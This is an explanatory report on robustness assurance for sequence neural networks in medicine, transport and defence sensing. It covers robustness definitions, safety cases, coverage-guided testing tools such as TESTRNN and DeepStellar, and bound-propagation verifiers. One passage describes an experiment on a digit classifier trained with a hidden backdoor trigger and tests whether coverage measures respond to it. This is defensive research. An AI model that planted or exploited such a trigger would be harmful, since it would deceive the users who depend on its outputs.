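# Robustness assurance for neural networks in medicine, transport and defence sensing

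## What a robustness claim says and how it supports deployment

Robustness assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that a neural network still gives the right output when noise, interference or deliberate tampering disturbs its input. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from example data. Engineers do not write the rule by which a network turns a heart trace into a diagnosis, so they cannot confirm the rule by reading it. Where an error can injure or kill, developers have to justify using the network in some other way, often partly with a robustness claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that different teams may mean quite different things by a robustness claim.

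### Three systems that read sequences

The networks discussed here are sequence models, which take an ordered series as input. Typical inputs are a waveform in medicine, a vehicle track in transport and a run of sonar frames in defence.

A heart-rhythm classifier labels each stretch of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with a rhythm such as normal or atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke). According to *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, one such classifier, DeepRhythmAI, and 167 technicians annotated 14,606 recordings averaging two weeks each, and panels of cardiologists then judged a sample of 5,235 rhythm events. The model detected 98.6% of the critical arrhythmias and the technicians 80.3%, but the model also raised more false alarms (12 per 1,000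 patient-days, against 5 for the technicians).

A road-user trajectory predictor takes the positions of a pedestrian, cyclist or car over the past few seconds and outputs probable positions for the next few. The vehicle's path-planning software uses this forecast when computing whether to brake.

A sonar or radar contact classifier assigns an echo or a received sound to a class of object, such as a tanker or a tug. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) reports that convolutional and recurrent networks have made the classification of ships' underwater noise much more accurate on two public collections of recordings, ShipsEar and DeepShip. These networks take as input charts of the sound's energy at each frequency over time.

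### How a recurrent network processes a sequence

An ordinary feedforward network treats each input separately. A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in one time step after another and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The most common kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a second set as well, the cell state, as its longer-lasting store. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, define its operation by equations that come to the following at time step $t$. The network first computes three gates from the new input and the previous hidden state:

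$$f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(U_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

It then forms a candidate for storage, updates the cell state and produces the new hidden state:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c x_t + V_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $h_t$ the hidden state and $c_t$ the cell state; both states start as zeros. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content the network may store. The matrices $U$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ hold the trained weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and the circled dot means element-by-element multiplication.

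The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state, so a value near 1 keeps it and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new information is added to the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which goes to the next time step and to the later layers that produce the final class. In an ECG classifier, the cell state might hold the timing of the last few beats, since uneven spacing is a sign of atrial fibrillation.

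Disturbances need special care in sequence models such as LSTMs, because the long memory these models are used for can also preserve errors. If a burst of noise at one step puts an error into the cell state, then along the direct path every later step multiplies that error by the forget gate's value. About 37% of the error remains after 100 steps if that value is 0.99, but almost none if it is 0.9.

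A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, carries no state from step to step. It splits the sequence into pieces called tokens. In each layer, it computes weights for how much every other token bears on a given token (an operation called attention) and mixes the tokens according to those weights. Extra numbers mark each token's position, because attention alone ignores order. Research on ship noise has moved toward transformers, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) cites one that reached 80.22% accuracy on DeepShip. Tests that refer to a forget gate cannot be applied to a transformer, because it has none. Definitions of robustness apply to models with or without a forget gate, because they refer only to inputs and outputs.

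### Local robustness and the maximum safe radius

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define local robustness for a network $f$, an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, and a bound $\epsilon$:

$$\forall x' \in \mathbb{B}_p(x, \epsilon): \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = y$$

The ball $\mathbb{B}_p(x, \epsilon)$ is the set of all inputs whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. The robustness claim requires the model to give the true class the highest score for every input in the ball. A single $x'$ in the ball that the model assigns to a different class is an adversarial example and disproves the claim. A trajectory predictor outputs a path, so its condition needs a tolerance instead. For instance, the forecast may move by 20 centimetres, but not into the next lane.

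Other definitions require only that the decision at $x'$ match the decision at $x$. The two versions agree where the network classifies $x$ correctly and differ where it does not. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the extreme case of a classifier that labels every picture "dog". Its decision never changes, so it is perfectly robust in the weaker sense, even though it is useless.

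The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change at any one sample of the signal. An ECG claim with $\epsilon = 0.05$ millivolts then covers any combination of changes that moves each sample up or down by at most 0.05 millivolts, including patterns that no electrode would produce. It does not cover the slow drift of half a millivolt that a patient's breathing can cause.

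The maximum safe radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which the decision at $x$ holds throughout the ball. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call computing it exactly intractable, so researchers bound it instead. If a proof succeeds at 0.02 millivolts and a search finds an adversarial example at 0.09, the radius lies between those values. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) applies the same definition to video, where $x$ is a series of frames. The radius always applies to a single input. A developer who has bounds for 1,000 heart traces therefore has no guarantee for the next patient's trace unless it falls inside one of the balls.

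### Accuracy, distribution shift and reliability

A network can become less accurate as it becomes more robust, where accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs it classifies correctly. Dong and colleagues trained one classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, and another with adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed inputs in the training data. The adversarially trained network was more robust, but it misclassified 16.3% of undisturbed test pictures, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary one. For a traffic-sign detector on a small ground robot, adversarial training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can leave the system less reliable than before.

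Distribution shift is a difference between development data and the data encountered in use. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites a German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, which separates adversarial robustness (against inputs crafted to do harm) from corruption robustness (against unintended changes in the data, including distribution shift). For ECG monitors, *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* lists the changes that occur when a patient leaves the hospital bed: movement, different electrode placement, different skin impedance, and activities that no inpatient recording contains. Most studies in that field report accuracy only on clean benchmark data. A small ball around a recording from a resting patient is unlikely to contain a recording of the same patient climbing stairs.

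Reliability concerns how often the network fails in use, and it cannot be stated without an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet. Dong and colleagues write the probability of misclassification on a random input as

$$\lambda = \int_{x \in X} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the network misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ is the operational profile. The weighting matters. In a synthetic problem with two input numbers they divided the input space into 62,500 cells and estimated the rate of error in each. The plain average over the cells was 0.30%. Weighted by the profile it was 0.49%, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most frequent.

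International standards disagree on how robustness and reliability relate. As Wang and colleagues point out, the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, while ISO/IEC TR 24028 makes reliability a part of robustness. A reader told only that a network is "robust" according to an international standard therefore cannot tell which property its developer measured.

### From a robust network to a deployed system

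Developers write an assurance case to show why a property of a network justifies permission to use it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. A top claim, such as "this monitor is acceptably safe for adults at home", rests on sub-claims, and the lowest sub-claims rest on evidence such as test results, proofs and field records. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

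Robustness results enter at the bottom. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, hold that such results can support low-level claims but cannot by themselves justify a claim that the whole system is safe. Between the two stand further claims, and each step up needs an assumption. For the heart-rhythm classifier the chain looks like this:

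| Claim | Assumption needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| On 1,000 test recordings, no change of up to 0.05 millivolts alters the correct label | None beyond a sound proof for each recording |
| On those recordings, the network withstands the disturbances that matter | The specification is right |
| The network seldom errs on the recordings that patients will produce | The inputs tested represent use |
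| The monitor as a whole seldom causes harm | The component result holds in the system |
| A hospital may put the monitor into service and keep it there | Conditions do not change |

A correct specification uses a ball large enough to include the disturbances of interest and small enough that the true answer is the same everywhere inside it. On the second requirement, Dong and colleagues point to earlier findings that, in image collections, half the smallest gap between pictures of different classes was three to seven times the usual $\epsilon$. This is reassuring for images, but the developer of an ECG or sonar classifier would have to measure the gap again on those signals. The choice of distance is a further difficulty, because comparing two traces sample by sample gives a large distance when a heartbeat comes 20 milliseconds late, even where a cardiologist would read the same rhythm.

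How developers collect data partly determines whether the tested inputs represent real use. Developers often balance the classes so that the network also learns the rare ones, and Dong and colleagues concede that their own assumption, that the data set follows the operational profile, may then fail. Dangerous rhythms, for example, are far more common in a balanced ECG data set than among the people who will wear the monitor. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that searches for adversarial examples tend to use the testing budget on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in operation.

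Software can cause a physical accident only through the system it is part of. Dong and colleagues trace how this could happen in a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. If its network misclassifies an object, the obstacle-avoidance and path-planning software receives a wrong value, and the vehicle may come too close to the structure or hit it. An engineer can use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to work backwards from a tolerable collision rate to a tolerable misclassification rate. Dong and colleagues cover only classification and leave localisation, the timing of detections and object tracking for later work. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2020 framework that an input that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other, so a backup channel helps less than one might expect.

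Even if every earlier step is well argued, the argument applies only to a fixed network in a fixed environment. The 2020 framework states this assumption and identifies changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for any argument from field experience. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* cites evidence that accuracy drifts over time in consumer devices that screen for atrial fibrillation. One response is to release a system under operating restrictions and relax them as favourable data accumulate. The framework describes this as existing practice where the initial evidence falls short.

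### Four views of the evidence

Views differ on which evidence can support this chain. Advocates of test coverage hold that tests are less likely to miss defects if they trigger more of a network's internal conditions. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) take this view in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, but they class their method as debug testing, which looks for failures to fix, and accept that only operational testing, on inputs typical of use, can give confidence in reliability. Advocates of mathematical proof want a guarantee for every input in a stated region, which no finite set of tests can give. Others, drawing on software reliability engineering, want statistical estimates of failure rates on inputs sampled as they occur in use. The authorities that oversee medical devices, aircraft, road vehicles and military equipment look for evidence from the whole life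 cycle, from data collection to monitoring after release, and treat test results as one part of it.

These views differ on whether higher coverage means that fewer failures remain. They also differ on whether small mathematical perturbations represent the conditions that a system meets on a patient's chest, in traffic or at sea, and on whether evidence about a network also applies to the system around it.

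## The case for test coverage inside the network

A test can reveal a fault in a line of code only if it runs that line. Software engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of a program's internal parts that a set of tests has exercised. A gap in coverage points to untested behaviour, though high coverage does not prove a program correct. Advocates of coverage testing for neural networks start from this reasoning.

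### Structural coverage in aviation software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more test coverage where a failure could do more harm. For Level A software, whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, it requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false check, and a decision is the logical expression that combines conditions. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same.

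Suppose a program permits reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight (A) and the pilot has pulled the lever (B). Three tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | permitted |
| 2 | false | true | refused |
| 3 | true | false | refused |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different outcomes, which shows the effect of A. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B. A weaker criterion requires only that the decision come out both true and false, so two tests would satisfy it, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Those two tests would miss the mistake of writing "or" instead of "and", because both versions of the program give the same results on them. Tests 2 and 3 expose the mistake. The number of tests needed can grow slowly as conditions are added, since ten conditions need as few as 11 tests, although they have 1,024 possible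 combinations.

### From statements to neurons

This idea does not transfer directly to a neural network. A program that computes a feedforward network typically runs the same instructions for every input, so a single test would execute all of its code. Researchers had to choose something else to count. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, trace the first answer to DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017 that treats a neuron as the counterpart of a program statement. A neuron is one computing unit of the network, and a test covers it by driving its output above a threshold $\theta$, such as 0.5. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

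$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{some } x \in T \text{ gives } n(x) > \theta\}|}{|N|}$$

A year later DeepGauge replaced the single threshold with finer divisions. It divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data into $k$ equal sections, each of which the tests should reach. If a neuron's output ran from −0.2 to 0.8 in training and $k$ is 10, a test that produces 0.37 covers the sixth section. An output of 0.9 falls outside the range and counts towards two other criteria, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage. DeepGauge includes these criteria because a network may behave unpredictably when neuron outputs leave the range seen in training.

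Sun and colleagues (2018) adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating the neurons of one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. For each such pair of neurons, their sign-sign criterion requires two inputs between which both neurons change sign while the rest of the condition neuron's layer keeps its signs. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value. A layer of 100 neurons followed by one of 50 yields 5,000 neuron pairs to cover. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) judge in *DeepCruiser* that poor scaling limits the usefulness of these criteria.

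Neuron coverage measures also appear in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11:2020, which Wang and colleagues describe as guidelines on testing AI-based systems. Because it is a technical report, it does not require testers to reach any level of coverage.

These measures work poorly for recurrent networks. An engineer can unroll an RNN by treating each time step as a layer, but the number of layers then varies with the length of the input. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tried neuron coverage on a language model with two layers and ten time steps, counting the cell at each step as one neuron, which gave only 20 neurons. It took at most four inputs to reach 100% coverage, and testing guided by neuron coverage found no adversarial inputs.

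### Abstract states and transitions

DeepStellar (2019), which Du and colleagues first circulated as DeepCruiser, measures how thoroughly tests exercise an RNN's memory. The tool runs training sequences through the network and records the vector of hidden-state values at every step. These vectors may have thousands of components, so it uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which they vary most. It divides each direction into equal intervals, which splits the space into boxes. Each box is an abstract state, and a move between boxes from one time step to the next is an abstract transition, so a heart trace can be represented as a sequence of boxes.

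If $\hat{S}_M$ is the set of abstract states visited by the training data and $\hat{S}_T$ the set visited by the tests, and $\hat{\delta}_M$ and $\hat{\delta}_T$ are the corresponding sets of transitions, then basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are

$$\mathrm{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|} \qquad \mathrm{BTCov} = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}$$

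State boundary coverage is the share of boxes outside the familiar region, but within a set number of steps of it, that the tests reach. DeepCruiser has two further criteria, which count the kinds of input the tests supply at each state and how often each transition occurred in training. *DeepCover* (2024) lists a slightly different set of five criteria for DeepStellar, including two weighted criteria that emphasise rarely visited states and transitions.

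Du and colleagues tried DeepCruiser on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, whose LSTM has a state vector of 2,048 numbers. They reduced this vector to three directions and divided each into intervals. With 10 intervals per direction, the abstract model had 553 states out of 1,000 possible boxes, and with 100 it had 263,106 out of a million. They then took 100 recordings that the network transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 variants, using changes such as added noise or altered volume, speed or pitch. They limited the changes with the aim of keeping the words recognisable to a listener. Variants with more transcription errors tended to share fewer abstract states with their originals.

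This correlation gives the method some support, but stronger distortion could cause both the errors and the unfamiliar states. In another experiment, 12 hours of guided generation raised basic state coverage from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest. Du and colleagues report no comparison run without guidance. The starting figures also show that the coverage percentage depends strongly on the size of the boxes.

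### Boundary, step-wise and temporal coverage

Huang and colleagues object that nobody knows how faithfully such an abstract model represents the network, and that DeepStellar leaves out the gates. Their tool TESTRNN, whose development the UK Ministry of Defence partly sponsored, takes measurements directly from the parts of an LSTM. It first reduces each vector to a few numbers. For the forget gate it takes the average over all elements, and for the hidden state it adds up the positive and the negative elements separately:

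$$\xi_t^{f} = \frac{1}{|f_t|}\sum_j f_t(j) \qquad \xi_t^{h,+} = \sum_{h_t(j)>0} h_t(j) \qquad \xi_t^{h,-} = \sum_{h_t(j)<0} h_t(j)$$

The change in the hidden state from one step to the next is then

$$\Delta\xi_t^{h} = |\xi_t^{h,+} - \xi_{t-1}^{h,+}| + |\xi_t^{h,-} - \xi_{t-1}^{h,-}|$$

The tool rescales each quantity so that the training minimum becomes 0 and the training maximum becomes 1. With $N$ for this rescaling, the test conditions at time step $t$ are

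$$\text{boundary: } N(\xi_t^{f}) \geq \alpha_{max} \ \text{ or } \ N(\xi_t^{f}) \leq \alpha_{min} \qquad \text{step-wise: } N(\Delta\xi_t^{h}) \geq \alpha_{SC}$$

Coverage is the share of conditions that at least one test has met, with the upper and lower boundary conditions counted separately. Boundary coverage shows whether the tests have pushed the forget gate to an extreme, where the network keeps or discards nearly everything. Step-wise coverage shows whether the tests have caused a large update of the hidden state. In a network that classifies film reviews, words such as "horrible" cause larger updates than words such as "movie".

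The following example uses invented values, with four time steps and two elements in each vector. In training, the average forget gate ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 and the change in hidden state from 0 to 1.2. The thresholds are the ones Huang and colleagues used, 0.8 for the upper boundary and 0.6 for step-wise coverage. The example leaves out the lower boundary.

| Step | Forget gate | Average | Rescaled | Hidden state | Change | Rescaled |
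|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.88** | 0.7, −0.4 | 0.8 | **0.67** |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.3, −0.5 | 0.9 | **0.75** |

The bold values reach their thresholds. This input meets one of four boundary conditions and two of four step-wise conditions, so boundary coverage is 25% and step-wise coverage is 50%. A second input that pushed the forget gate past the threshold at step 4 would raise boundary coverage to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would have the same effect without further testing.

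Temporal coverage concerns how the memory changes over many steps. The tool adds the positive and negative sums for the hidden state at each step and plots the absolute value of the result as a curve. It divides the curve into segments of equal length and averages each one. It then standardises the averages and replaces each with a letter for the range it falls in, so a curve might become "acbab". With 5 segments and 3 letters there are $3^5 = 243$ possible patterns, and each is a test condition. Temporal coverage of 70% therefore means that the tests have produced at least 171 different patterns. With 10 segments, there would be 59,049 possible patterns.

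### Generating the tests and judging the results

TESTRNN starts with a set of seed inputs, usually taken from the training data. It picks an input, alters it slightly, adds the result to the set and repeats until coverage reaches a target. The alterations are random at first. The tool adds noise to images and video. It swaps, inserts or deletes words in text, or replaces them with synonyms. The network takes molecules as strings of symbols, so the tool alters these by writing the same molecule in a different order.

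When random changes no longer raise coverage much, the tool switches to targeted mutation. It chooses an unmet condition and the existing test that comes closest to meeting it. In the example above, the boundary condition at step 4 misses its threshold by 0.05. The tool makes many random variants of that test, keeps those with the smallest shortfall and varies them again, until one meets the condition or the search runs out of rounds. This is a genetic algorithm without crossover, because splicing two inputs together might produce a meaningless one.

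Huang and colleagues had been more cautious in 2019. To avoid gaming the criteria, their first paper on the tool did not use the coverage measures as targets, in line with advice that Chilenski and Miller gave for MC/DC in 1994. The concern applies to targeted mutation because a search that rewards inputs for crossing a threshold will tend to raise the coverage figure, even if the inputs it finds matter little in use.

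Testers also need an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is right. TESTRNN uses a ball around each seed, with a radius chosen so that a person should see no difference between inputs inside it. A test fails if it lies inside the ball and the network gives it a different class from the seed. This is the same condition as local robustness, but the tool checks only a sample of points in the ball, whereas a proof would cover all of them. Inputs outside the ball can add to coverage, but they never count as failures under the oracle.

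### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested four LSTM networks. One reads the rows of a handwritten digit from top to bottom, and another labels film reviews as positive or negative. The third predicts a molecule's lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat), and the fourth recognises human actions in video. The figures below are averages over five runs, each starting from 200 seeds. The last column gives the number of different seeds that led to adversarial inputs.

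| Network | Tests | Mutation | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal | Adversarial inputs | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | random | 57% | 52% | 66% | 226 | 18 |
| | 10,000 | targeted | 100% | 100% | 79% | 244 | 32 |
| Reviews | 10,000 | random | 84% | 40% | 77% | 308 | 88 |
| | 10,000 | targeted | 100% | 58% | 82% | 367 | 97 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | random | 95% | 100% | 91% | 812 | 190 |
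| | 2,000 | targeted | 100% | 100% | 95% | 834 | 194 |
| Video | 10,000 | random | 82% | 90% | 31% | 3,613 | 112 |
| | 10,000 | targeted | 100% | 100% | 66% | 4,201 | 156 |

Targeted mutation raised coverage far more than it raised the number of failures. On the digit network, boundary coverage rose from 57% to 100%, while the number of adversarial inputs rose by 8%. The failures did come from more varied starting points (32 seeds instead of 18), which is the benefit Huang and colleagues say they want. The 100% figures also cover few conditions. For the digit network, the tool examined steps 4 to 24 with one boundary condition per step, or 21 conditions.

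The new measures distinguish narrow test sets from broad ones better than neuron coverage does. When Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 tests from images of a single digit, neuron coverage was already 93%, while boundary coverage was 10% and temporal coverage 38%. With seeds from all ten digits, boundary coverage rose to 95% and temporal coverage to 79%. By analogy, if a developer's sonar recordings came mostly from one kind of ship, the LSTM measures might reveal this when neuron coverage would not.

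Another experiment used temporal coverage as the stopping point and compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. Both lipophilicity networks reached 95% coverage, but 37.1% of the tests generated for the first were adversarial, against 1.0% for the second. The failure rates therefore showed a large difference in robustness that the coverage figures did not.

A narrower experiment tested whether the coverage measures respond to a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Huang and colleagues trained one normal digit classifier and one with a backdoor, which still classified 98.7% of clean images correctly. Adding clean test images to the training images did not change the backdoored network's coverage. Adding images with the trigger raised it slightly. For example, step-wise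 coverage for the digit 0 rose from 18% to 25%. The same trigger caused no rise in the normal network. The measures therefore respond to backdoor inputs, but the tool did not discover an unknown backdoor, since the experimenters already had the trigger. Huang and colleagues say that accurate detection would need more refined measures.

TESTRNN and DeepStellar both generated 100,000 tests from 100 seeds on the digit task. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial inputs when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. TESTRNN found 1,778 with random mutation and 1,830 with targeted mutation, so most of its lead did not come from targeting coverage. The coverage results favour TESTRNN more clearly. Its targeted tests reached 78% of DeepStellar's basic states and 64% of its basic transitions, close to what DeepStellar's own tests achieved. DeepStellar's transition-guided tests reached only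 10% boundary, 24% step-wise and 20% temporal coverage.

RNN-Test, the tool of Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University, needs no thresholds from training data. Its hidden state coverage counts how many elements of the hidden state have at some point been the largest in their vector, on the assumption that the largest element influences the prediction most. Its cell state coverage divides the range from −1 to 1 into five sections and measures how many cell-state values fall into each. The tool computes small changes to an input that would activate uncovered elements, and combines this with a search for inputs that break the normal relation between successive states. On a digit LSTM, its rate of adversarial inputs was 53% to 66% higher than TESTRNN's. Huang and colleagues reply that RNN-Test's coverage measures are special cases of boundary coverage and ignore the order of events.

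### Diverse and natural failures

Huang and colleagues regard coverage-guided testing as debug testing, so they do not present these results as evidence that a network is safe. They also accept earlier findings of only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. They argue that a useful measure need not correlate closely with adversarial examples, because these are only one of the many types of defect a tester wants to find.

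The argument for coverage is that it makes better use of a limited testing budget. Attack methods follow the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, so they tend to find many versions of the same weakness, which users may rarely trigger. Tests spread over different internal behaviours should uncover several separate weaknesses. This matters most when the developer does not yet know how people will use the system, or when that use is changing.

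Absurd inputs can easily provide variety, so Huang and colleagues also want tests to be natural, meaning close to real data. For two seed images, they compared adversarial inputs from TESTRNN, DeepStellar and a gradient attack. TESTRNN's inputs were spread most evenly around the seed and changed it least, on average about half as much as those from the other two methods. However, the size of a change is only a rough measure of how natural the input is.

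Failures found in this way can help improve a network. Guo and colleagues report that retraining a language model on inputs from RNN-Test improved its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next word, by 12.6%. Coverage records can also help engineers understand a network. In the digit classifier, counts of how often each condition was met suggested that the LSTM discards the blank rows at the top, reacts strongly to rows with ink and hardly updates its memory near the bottom. Similar counts for an ECG classifier might show that it ignores part of each heartbeat.

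### Transformers and recent sequence models

The experiments on recurrent networks date from 2018 to 2021, and none of the networks described here processes heart traces, vehicle tracks or sonar returns. Researchers have continued to develop new criteria, mostly for other network designs. The survey by Guo and colleagues, which covers publications up to April 2025, lists no criterion for recurrent networks later than 2022. It does not list *DeepCover*, which in 2024 again extracted a state machine from a recurrent network and used it both to measure coverage and to predict errors during operation.

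The survey lists only one criterion for transformers, MNCOVER (2022). It records the values that represent each word and the attention weights between pairs of words, divides the ranges seen in training into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. A filter removes words and pairs that matter little to the result. The only criterion the survey dates to 2025, Markov Chain Coverage, is for feedforward networks. FalsifyAI (2023), which is closer to vehicle control, tests controllers that process a continuous stream of sensor signals. One of its measures is the share of neurons that stay active for a given time.

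In October 2026, *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* described the use of neuron coverage on transformer-based language models as largely unexplored. The developer of a transformer that classifies sonar contacts therefore has little earlier work to use. MNCOVER's sections could in principle describe frames of sound instead of words, but the developer would have to derive them from sonar recordings and test whether they reveal any failures.

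## The case for mathematical proof of robustness

A test shows what a network does with one input, while a proof of robustness covers every input in a stated region, including those no tester would think to try. For example, a ten-second ECG recorded at 250 samples per second has 2,500 samples. If each sample can move up or down by as much as 0.05 millivolts, testing every combination of just the two extremes would take $2^{2500}$ tests, a number with 753 digits.

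A valid proof also holds against every attack that stays inside the region it covers, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) note in *RNN-Guard* that stronger attacks often defeat defences based on rules of thumb. However, a proof does not show whether the region contains the disturbances that matter in practice.

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Exact verifiers always find a proof or a counterexample if they have enough time, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers for sequence models therefore use approximation. These verifiers are sound, meaning they never certify an input wrongly, but they fail to certify some inputs on which the network is robust.

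### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation computes limits on a network's output from limits on its input. The verifier replaces each part that is hard to analyse with a simpler one that allows at least as many outputs. If even the simplified network cannot reach a wrong decision, the real one cannot either. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, set out a calculation for recurrent networks that comes to five steps:

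1. State the input region. If $\epsilon$ limits the change at any one sample, sample $x_i$ may lie anywhere between $x_i - \epsilon$ and $x_i + \epsilon$.
2. Compute the range of each weighted sum. In the first layer, a neuron that computes $w \cdot x + b$ can move by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ in either direction.
3. Enclose each nonlinear function between two straight lines over the range it receives.
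4. Substitute these lines backwards from the output towards the input, until the bounds on the class scores are linear expressions in the original input.
5. Find the worst value of these expressions over the region and compare the classes.

Let $m$ be the margin, the score of the true class minus the score of a rival class. For a sequence with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and any disturbed version $x'$, the last step gives

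$$m(x') \;\geq\; c + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( a_t \cdot x_t - \epsilon \lVert a_t \rVert_q \right)$$

The constant $c$ and the vectors $a_t$ come from the backward substitution. The norm $q$ depends on the distance measure through $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so for $p = \infty$ it is the sum of absolute values. If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, the verifier has certified the input.

The method loses precision in step 3. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If its input can range from −0.04 to 0.09, Lin and Hong's two enclosing lines have a slope of 0.69 and lie 0.028 apart. The verifier must allow for any output between them, although ReLU gives only one output for each input. If the range were entirely above or below zero, ReLU would be a straight line there and there would be no gap.

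### Why recurrence makes the bounds loose

In a recurrent network, any slack in the bounds on one hidden state enters the bounds on the next. A simple case shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and each time step rotates it by 45 degrees, with no new input and no nonlinear function:

$$h_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_t$$

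If both numbers can start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the possible states fill a square. Eight rotations make a full turn and return the possible states to exactly the original square.

A verifier that stores only a separate range for each number gets a much worse answer. After one step the true set is a square on one corner, which reaches 0.141 along each axis. The smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the original. At the next step the verifier rotates this box, including corners that no real state can reach, and draws a new box around the result, so every step multiplies the width by $\sqrt{2}$. After 8 steps the box runs from −1.6 to 1.6, which is $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times too wide. After 30 steps it would be 32,768 times too wide.

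The error arises because separate ranges discard the relation between the two numbers. Backward substitution keeps that relation. It multiplies the eight rotations together, and because they cancel out, it recovers the original square. But real recurrent networks also apply nonlinear functions at every step, and each adds an approximation error that substitution cannot remove.

LSTMs are even harder to verify because they multiply one variable by another. For example, the output gate multiplies the squashed cell state, which gives an expression of the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. Its graph is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible values, so the verifier needs one plane above the surface and one below, and no simple formula gives the best planes.

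### Verifiers for LSTMs, from POPQORN to DeepPrism

POPQORN (2019) extended linear bounds to recurrent networks. It is slow because it runs a separate gradient-based search for the bounding planes of each such operation. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced a verifier called PROVER, which avoids this search, in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. PROVER samples points on the surface, uses linear programming to fit a plane close to them, and then shifts the plane until it lies entirely on one side of the surface. Without this shift, the plane might cut through the surface away from the sampled points, which would make the proof invalid.

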